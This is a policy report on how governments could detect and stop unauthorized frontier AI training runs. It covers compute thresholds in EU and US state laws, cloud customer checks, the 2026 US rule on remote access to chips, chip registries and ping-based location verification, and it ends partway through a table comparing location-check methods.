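# Enforcement tools for detecting and stopping unauthorized frontier AI training

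## What counts as an unauthorized training run and what enforcers must prove

Developers create AI models through training runs, which use data to set a model's internal numbers over weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialized chips. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce one of the most capable models of its day. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have attached legal duties to runs above a certain size, and some researchers want governments to ban the largest runs. To enforce either kind of rule, enforcers must detect a run, identify who is behind it, show that it breaks the rule and stop it, often against the wishes of a developer who holds most of the evidence. Their tools range from customer checks at cloud companies to inspections, court orders and criminal charges, though some have not been put into practice.

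### The size of a frontier run

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and frontier runs take 10^25 of them or more, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments into which developers cut their training text). The 6 has a simple origin. As the model makes its prediction for a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change costs about four more.

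*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a figure of 3.8×10^25 FLOP for training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Dividing that compute by six times the number of parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text.

Enforcers can also estimate a run's total compute from its hardware. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used for comparison, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format usual for training. Real runs get perhaps 40 percent of that, or about 4×10^14, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), one chip therefore does about 3.5×10^21 FLOP, so completing a 10^26 FLOP run in that time takes some 29,000 chips. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its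 share of the server, the network and the cooling. The whole site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly the average use of 30,000 American homes.

The same arithmetic gives the physical size of a run at each of the thresholds that laws and proposals use:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 | 0.04 MW | EU indicator of a general-purpose model |
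| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | EU presumption of "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW | California, New York and Illinois laws |

Well-known models fall on different sides of these thresholds. Rahman lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3×10^24 FLOP and cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1×10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, the model's training compute was more than six times the European threshold but still below the American one.

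A developer knows its own N and D, but an outside enforcer usually knows neither and has to estimate compute from the chips. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes both approaches and treats the verification of declared and undeclared runs as a separate difficulty. The weak point of the hardware estimate is utilization. Suppose an inspector can prove that 29,000 H100s ran for a hundred days on one model. At 30 percent utilization, the run comes to 7.5×10^25 FLOP, which is under the American threshold, but at 50 percent it comes to 1.25×10^26, which is over it. When a run is close to a threshold, an enforcer therefore needs the developer's own records as well as a chip count to prove which side it falls on.

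### Why laws count compute

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are their real concern. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) defend this choice as practical, because training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that the proxy is imperfect. One of its examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech, which the Commission would not count as general-purpose.

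Chips appeal to enforcers because they are physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, points out that governments can count and withhold chips, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Large computing sites are also comparatively easy to detect, and TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, a bottleneck with no equivalent for training data or ideas.

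Proposals and laws differ on which compute to count. Developers first train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it with smaller runs. These include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the pre-training run, because that figure tracks the known relation between compute and capability. The American state laws count the refinement runs too. This closes a gap, since refinement can add a good deal of capability, but it makes the total harder to establish. The compute may come from several runs, months apart and at different sites, and the enforcer must show that they all went into the same model.

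### What the laws require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the laws now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or of learning that the model will meet it. The second case matters more because developers allocate chips for a large run well in advance. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the duty therefore extends into the planning phase. A company that has reserved 3,000 H100s for a hundred days of training on one model can calculate before it starts whether the run will cross the threshold.

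After notifying the Commission, a provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model without having been notified of it. However, Article 52 sets no waiting period and does not let the Commission refuse a training run.

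According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act's obligations apply to providers who place a model on the Union market, wherever they are established. Internal use also counts if the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. A company that trains a model in Texas, even in secret, therefore has nothing to notify if it neither offers the model in Europe nor uses it in those ways.

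The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments adopted in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but left the notification duty in place. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from experts and EU governments.

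California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has begun training one and intends to use that many. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law doesn't require developers to tell the state before they start a run. The legislature seems to have anticipated the enforcement problem, because it instructed the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027,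 and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it.

New York and Illinois have gone further, though neither law binds anyone yet. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a similar act on July 6, 2026, the first in the country to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its disclosure and whistleblower provisions also start on January 1, 2027, but its safety framework and audit requirements start in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

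The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's threshold of 10^26. Under the act, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file, a requirement California lacks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, has the same threshold and disclosure requirement.

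The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people to contact. It need not mention any training run, chip or data center, and neither act gives a ground on which the state could reject a complete statement, so the requirement is not a license. Some developers also fall outside the requirement. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 29,000-chip run above costs about $140 million, which a start-up could raise from investors without ever having earned $500 million in a year.

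US federal law requires less. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it lapsed in January 2025. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that the draft shares the state laws' threshold and many of their duties. The draft would block states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate model development, and it leaves out the New York and Illinois filing requirement. If passed in that form, it would remove the only US rules that make filing a condition of training.

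### What "unauthorized" can mean

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. China requires providers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, so its rule controls release rather than training. It is hard to rule out that some smaller jurisdiction requires a license to train, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board treats licensing as a possibility under a future international system. In the scheme it describes, developers would notify their government before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check for that notice before granting access to large amounts of compute.

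"Unauthorized" covers several different wrongs. In Europe, it can mean that a provider failed to report a model over the threshold or did too little about its risks. In California, it can mean that a large developer broke its own published framework or lied about it. From January 2027, it can mean training in New York or Illinois with no statement on file, which is closest to the everyday meaning. Under export controls, which restrict where goods may be sent, the wrong usually lies in how the chips reached their user, and the training run is mainly evidence of where they ended up.

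This weakens enforcement because when the offense is a missing document, the natural remedy is to supply it, and the run continues. To have the chips switched off, a regulator needs either a further legal power or a different kind of rule. According to Rahman's summary, Scher and colleagues propose a different kind of rule, an international agreement that would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Under that ban, the run itself would be the violation, and proving its size would be most of the case.

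### Six steps from the chips to the penalty

Whatever the rule, enforcement has six steps: find the hardware, identify who controls it, show that it is training a model, show that the training breaks the rule, stop the run, and punish those responsible.

Hardware is easiest to find at the largest sites. Rahman considers frontier-scale data centers impossible to hide because their power use and footprint show up in grid data and satellite images. That holds for a 40-megawatt site, but the hardware for a run at the EU threshold is harder to find, since 4 megawatts and 2,900 chips could fit into one part of an ordinary commercial data center. It is harder still to find if a developer splits the run among many small sites.

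Who controls a training run is a separate question from where it takes place, because the owner of the building, the owner of the chips, the customer renting them and the company that will keep the finished model can be four different firms in four countries. The ownership lists in the New York and Illinois filings would help identify who is in control, at least for companies that file.

Enforcers must also establish what kind of work the chips were doing. The same chips can be used to train models, answer users' questions, and run scientific simulations, and these uses can look alike from outside the building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that operators could add to existing machines, but notes that these devices cannot prove what the chips are computing.

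Enforcers must prove more than the amount of compute. For a missed EU notification, the Commission would need to prove the cumulative compute, the date on which the provider knew the model would cross the threshold, and a link to the Union market. California's attorney general would need to prove the compute, the developer's revenue, and that a required document was missing or false. Intent also matters, because the California and New York laws cover a developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. In the first weeks of a run, the only proof of that intent may be a budget or an internal plan.

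Enforcers have little time to halt a run. The EU's two-week notification window alone takes up about a seventh of a hundred-day run. If investigators need three months to get through the earlier steps, the run will be nearly over, and the developer will soon have a finished model that it can copy in hours. Punishment can come later, but only if a court can reach the defendant.

The steps do not have to happen in this order. An employee who comes forward can establish who is training what, and on which chips, in a single conversation. The EU's AI Office has a secure channel for such reports, and California prohibits developers from retaliating against staff who make them.

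### Three evaders and two scales

How well a tool works depends on whom it is up against, and three cases cover most of the range.

The first is a domestic developer training in its own data center, such as an American company with 29,000 H100s in California and revenue well over $500 million. The authorities know where the building is and who owns it, but they can't see the work inside, so the dispute will depend on the company's records and on whether its staff talk. The courts can also reach the company's assets, executives and customers.

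A foreign company that rents chips through intermediaries is harder to identify. It might rent 3,000 chips from a cloud provider in a third country through two resellers, so the provider knows only the name of the reseller it deals with directly. Enforcers could then locate the chips without knowing who is using them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that renting capacity in another jurisdiction can defeat checks based on where hardware is shipped or located.

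A national government can train a model on its own land, with its own electricity and guards. The New York and Illinois acts do not apply to it, because both define a "person" in terms of individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations. No domestic court can order a foreign government to switch off a cluster, so enforcers are left with intelligence, export controls and any treaty commitments that government has made.

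This report compares the tools across these cases on two scales. The first is status. A tool is *in force* if the law behind it binds people now, as SB 53 does. It is *passed* if a legislature has enacted it but it has yet to take effect, like the New York filing requirement, and *proposed* if it exists only as a bill, a draft or a published plan. A technical method is *undemonstrated* if nobody has shown that it works under realistic conditions. One example is chips that verify their own workload for a rival government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic experts think these would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think they are impossible.

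The other scale, difficulty of evasion, covers how much evasion adds to the cost of the run, how long it delays the model, and how likely it is to be discovered. Rahman estimates that spreading a 10^25 FLOP run over small sites with ordinary internet connections would roughly triple its cost, which might deter a company on a tight budget but probably not a government. Difficulty is low when the evader pays little extra, loses only days or weeks, and will probably go unnoticed. It is high when evasion multiplies the cost, delays the model by a year or more, or carries a better than even chance of discovery while there is still time to stop the run. Most tools fall in between, and few get the same rating against all three evaders.

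## Customer checks and reporting by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. These providers know where the chips are, how many each customer uses and who pays the bill, which an outside enforcer would have to work to discover. They can also cut a customer off within minutes. Governments can use this by placing duties on cloud providers, some much more demanding than others.

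A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a cloud provider to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before serving it. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. A reporting duty requires the provider to tell the government about certain kinds of work, such as a large training run. A license requirement is the strictest, because the provider may not serve the customer until the government approves.

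Suppose a Shenzhen company rents 3,000 H100s through a subsidiary in Singapore. A cloud provider with only a know-your-customer (KYC) duty would learn of the Shenzhen parent but could still rent out the chips. If the provider also had a reporting duty, officials would learn of the training run too, perhaps after it had started. A license requirement would let officials refuse permission.

### The 2024 cloud proposal

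The United States first tried to require customer checks by cloud providers through Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers, not AI developers. Hackers were renting American servers under false names, launching attacks from them and disappearing before investigators arrived.

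President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for US cloud companies to report foreign customers whose deals with them could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition of such models, the order applied to training runs above 10^26 FLOP on a powerful cluster in a single data center.

Commerce combined the two ideas in a proposed rule published on January 29, 2024. It would have required every US provider to keep a written customer identification program for collecting and checking each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. For companies, providers would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business.

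The proposal counted anyone who held at least 25 percent of a company or had substantial control over it. It included the control test because ownership percentages are easy to dilute. Someone who owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the customer has an indirect stake of 24 percent, just below the threshold, but may still choose the customer's directors.

Providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers, which would have had to run the same checks. A provider that learned of a covered training run would have had 15 days to report it to Commerce. The proposal did not require the customer to wait for a response, so the run could have gone ahead while officials read the report.

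Comments on the proposed rule closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left in place the 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks. Commerce does not seem to have finalized or formally withdrawn the rule since then, so it remains a proposal and is not binding.

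### How renting became an export question

Export controls were another option, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, had long treated cloud services as outside their scope. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data center could therefore rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them.

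TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to large Chinese technology companies. Because the chips stayed outside China, the renting itself did not require a license under BIS's interpretation of the rules.

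BIS began to address remote use in a limited way in January 2026, when it allowed case-by-case licenses to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China. One condition is that the Chinese buyer must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

### The rule of November 2026

A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The requirement covers exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

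The rule depends on who the customer is, so it applies equally to data centers in Norway and Malaysia. It covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country in BIS's "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this group has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong.

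A customer is also covered if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in one of those places. A subsidiary incorporated in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in Shenzhen.

Partial ownership is harder to judge, because a Beijing investor with 30 percent of a Singapore company is not obviously its parent. But BIS expects data centers and chip exporters doing due diligence to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed places. A provider that finds such a stake has reason to ask who runs the company. It may also have to ask this when a Chinese start-up moves its head office to Singapore but leaves its engineers in Hangzhou.

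A supplier's liability often depends on its "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a company ignores warning signs or deliberately avoids learning the facts. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions, but it has a good defense if it asks reasonable questions and receives convincing false answers.

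If a data center starts to provide significant compute to a covered company after the chips arrive, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a license at that point. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to a holder of the chips who had no part in the original sale. BIS also removed the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content, so building the chips into a server in Taiwan does not exempt them.

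Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a license to continue serving them. The deadline is February 17, 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Data centers that continue without a license "face future export restrictions", so a cloud company could lose its supply of new chips.

BIS may have chosen that threat because its case for punishing past services is weak. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable, and the advice of 2009 and 2014 would be an obvious defense.

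### What "significant" means in numbers

BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold, and they would draw around 1.1 megawatts.

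The number of chips needed to reach the threshold falls as chips improve. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the H200-class chips that BIS may license for China must have a TPP below 21,000. About 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold, compared with roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of around 36,000.

TPP measures capacity, whereas the thresholds in the EU and the American states count the total operations in a training run. Converting TPP into operations per day shows what a customer could train while staying just within the limit. Twelve million TPP is 7.5×10^17 operations per second in a 16-bit format. At 40 percent utilization, the customer gets 3×10^17 per second, or about 2.6×10^22 per day.

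| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time needed at 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 39 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 127 days |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | 4 years |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

Training in an 8-bit format could cut these times by up to half. Even so, a customer at the limit would need years to complete a run at the American threshold, and the model would be out of date by then. The same customer could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months without a license. The rule is therefore much better at keeping Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented computing power than at keeping them from training capable models that are slightly less advanced.

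A customer cannot avoid the limit by renting from several sites of the same operator if the sites work as one, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest, and it expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be key subjects in the public comments. If a customer split a run among unrelated providers, however, no single provider would see the total.

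The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But recommender systems run on the same chips as other AI work, so a provider relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running on the chips as well as who the customer is. A large social media company that also develops language models could truthfully say it needed thousands of chips for its recommender system, and the provider would have little way to notice if the company switched some of them to language model work.

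### Five more countries, and what suppliers report

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says the risk that chips sent there will end up somewhere else is higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier reports them. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly.

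This exemption covers only the requirement tied to the five countries. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a license but still needs one if it plans to rent significant amounts of their computing power to a Chinese company. The monthly reports cover chip shipments and don't replace the training reports in the 2024 proposal, so officials may learn that 3,000 chips went to an American company's site near Kuala Lumpur but not learn about the training run that later takes place on them.

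BIS also put pressure on governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and those countries could face penalties such as import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the US export control system. These penalties are a serious threat to a country whose data center industry depends on American chips, though BIS would have to be willing to impose them on trading partners such as Singapore.

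It is unclear how willingly the Bureau of Industry and Security will enforce the remote access rule, because it may not have wanted the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, had resisted the rule to the end.

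### The case for a statute

The House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. BIS can currently control exports, reexports and transfers of listed goods, and the bill would let it also control foreign persons' remote access to those goods. The bill would not itself require licenses or set a threshold, so BIS would still have to write the rules.

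In that respect the bill does less than the November rule, but its legal reach is wider. The November rule requires a license when someone ships chips or changes their use abroad. It appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips never left the United States. The bill would cover access itself, wherever the chips were. That would close a large gap, because much of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.

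A statute would also be harder to undo than a regulation. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the next administration announced within four months that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it. A later administration could also rescind the November rule.

Legal doubt is another reason to involve Congress. Wiley Rein finds that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services but doesn't entirely overturn it, so what BIS may control is still open to dispute. Commerce relied on the 2018 law to put the rule into effect before taking comments. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

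The rule has received warm support in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The bill still has to pass the Senate. In mid-November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the bill or something similar would likely move forward. On December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) still listed it as upcoming legislation in *No Red Flags*. The bill will lapse if the Senate has not acted by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027. An earlier version lapsed this way after the House passed it in September 2024.

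### Objections from industry

Cost is the most immediate complaint. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also reports that Nvidia had its partners stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that banks suspended lending for such projects. Some of the delayed or canceled business is presumably what the rule was meant to stop. The rest may come back once BIS starts granting licenses, so the figure isn't yet an estimate of the lasting damage.

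The burden of the checks themselves looks modest. Renting 760 H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs about $13 million a year. A provider normally negotiates a contract of that size in person and checks whether the customer can pay, so asking who owns the customer adds fairly little work. The objection about burden applied more strongly to the 2024 proposal, which would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, including those renting a single server for a few dollars a month.

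A more serious objection is that the rule may push training into China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued before the rule that American companies competing abroad help to hold back Chinese rivals. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training models inside China and using overseas data centers to run them. A training run that moved from a commercial data center in Malaysia to one in Inner Mongolia would no longer be visible to any provider that might report it.

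Those who favor the rule can answer that seeing a run is of little use without the power to stop it, and that chips are scarcer inside China. The argument depends on how scarce they are. If Chinese developers can find enough chips at home, the rule makes the United States lose information and business for little gain. Otherwise, each large rental that BIS blocks forces a developer to shrink, delay or cancel a run. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones harm American interests.

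### Against the three evaders

A domestic developer that trains in its own data center does not have to evade customer checks, because it has no cloud provider and nobody outside the company can check or report its training. Renting computing power from a provider would change little, because the 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers and the November rule is aimed at companies from embargoed countries.

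Requiring cluster owners to report would fix this. BIS proposed such a requirement in September 2024, in a draft rule that would have required quarterly reports from developers planning very large training runs and owners of very large clusters. That draft was also based on the Biden administration's AI policy, and BIS does not seem to have issued a final version.

The November rule was written for cases like that of the foreign company renting through intermediaries. The company's 3,000 H100s come to about 47 million TPP, nearly four times the limit. BIS covers indirect as well as direct access, so the rule still applies with two resellers between the company and the data center. But the resellers make knowledge harder to prove, because the data center knows the first reseller, that reseller knows the second, and perhaps only the second knows the company in Shenzhen.

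A shell company takes weeks to set up and costs very little compared with the training run, which costs $14.4 million for a hundred days at $2 per chip-hour. The documents a provider sees usually come from the customer, and official records may not help to check them. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the government, so there is often no federal record of who owns or controls a Delaware company.

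The size of the bill makes evasion harder, though. A three-month-old company with almost no product or staff that wants $14.4 million of computing is suspicious, and a provider that accepts it as a customer risks having "knowledge" in the legal sense. Providers can ask where the money comes from and require resellers to name the final customer.

It is easy to evade a provider that only collects documents. Evasion is moderately difficult if the provider also traces payments and end users, because it could then realistically discover the run and end it the same day. The weakness of these checks is that the provider has a financial incentive not to find a violation, since it earns the $14.4 million.

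Such checks can't stop a state from training on its own cloud, because the provider may be state-owned or a private company that can't refuse its government. The United States can still try to keep chips from reaching such a state, but Patel and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already ended up in China. By the earlier arithmetic, that is enough for more than 35 clusters, each able to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days.

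A state can also rent computing power abroad, and it can hide this more easily than a private evader can. It can give a front company real offices, staff and revenue, and issue it genuine registration papers. A provider's due diligence would probably miss such a company, so intelligence agencies are more likely to discover it.

The KYC condition on H200-class exports is even weaker because it relies on a buyer in China to keep out users the US has barred. If the barred user is the Chinese military, the buyer would have to refuse its own government and report truthfully to the US about it.

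## Chip registries and location checks

A cloud provider can check who uses its chips only while it has them. Once the chips are sold or shipped abroad, its customer records no longer show who uses them, so several proposals would track the hardware instead. A chip registry is an official record of who holds each AI chip and where, updated whenever a chip is sold, moved or disposed of. Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is.

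A registry entry is a statement by the chip's holder, who may be lying. A location check gives physical evidence of where the chip is, but it can't show who owns the chip or what it is computing. Suppose a Malaysian company sells 3,000 H100s to a firm with a parent in Shenzhen, and the chips stay in the same building near Kuala Lumpur. They would pass every location check, and only an ownership record would show the change. Location checks also need a registry, because a chip's location means little without a record of where it is supposed to be.

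### Ownership records

As of December 2026, no government appears to keep a chip registry. BIS has some of the records that would go into one, such as license applications and the monthly shipment reports under its November rule. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

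The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that BIS require a notice for every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip, and argued that BIS could do this under its existing powers. Together, the notices would form a registry of controlled chips outside the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a register of clusters that would go much further, because it would also include domestic clusters.

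A registry would let enforcers add up each company's chips. If it showed that one company had 2,900 H100s at a single address, officials would know that the company could reach the EU threshold in a hundred days, and they could ask what it was training. Some entries might be false, but requiring both sellers and buyers to report would expose some of these, because a buyer who left out 500 chips would contradict the seller's report. Officials could also check the reported total against the manufacturer's sales figures.

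### How a chip can prove where it is

The leading technical method is ping-based location verification, which times a message to the chip and back. It works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in the chip. It keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't create them.
2. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number.
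3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. Because the number is new, a recording of an earlier reply is useless.
4. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
5. The delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip, since no signal travels faster than light.

The last step uses the formula

d ≤ c × t / 2

where d is the distance, t the delay and c the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

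Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling in each direction, so the chip is within 1,500 km. The nearest point of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. It could still be in Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is at the address its owner gave.

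A false internet address would not help a smuggler. If a computer in Singapore relayed messages to a chip in Shenzhen, the challenge would still have to reach Shenzhen for the chip to sign it. The round trip between the two cities is about 5,200 km, which takes light at least 17 milliseconds. The smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, and a delay would only widen the area where the chip might be.

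Real signals travel slower than light in a vacuum. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives about 200 km per millisecond for optical fiber, which would reduce the 1,500 km in the example to 1,000 km. The 1,500 km figure is safer for enforcers to use, because a smuggler might find a link faster than fiber but can't send signals faster than light.

Slow networks can also keep honest owners from proving where their chips are. A chip 1,000 km from the server might take 20 milliseconds to answer because its messages take a roundabout route, and that is long enough for light to travel to southern China and back. The landmark servers therefore have to be fairly close to the chips, especially near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China, which leaves the chip almost no time to sign.

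Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is unreliable for checking where chips are because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

### The CSET study

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare the main ways of checking a chip's location. They judge each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

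The study covers five categories, one of which, geolocation, has three variants. Feldgoise described the results in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*:

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The holder sends in chips for examination | No |
| Video inspection | The holder shows the chips on camera | No |
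| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the operator's hardware | No |
| Satellite geolocation | The chip uses GPS signals | No |
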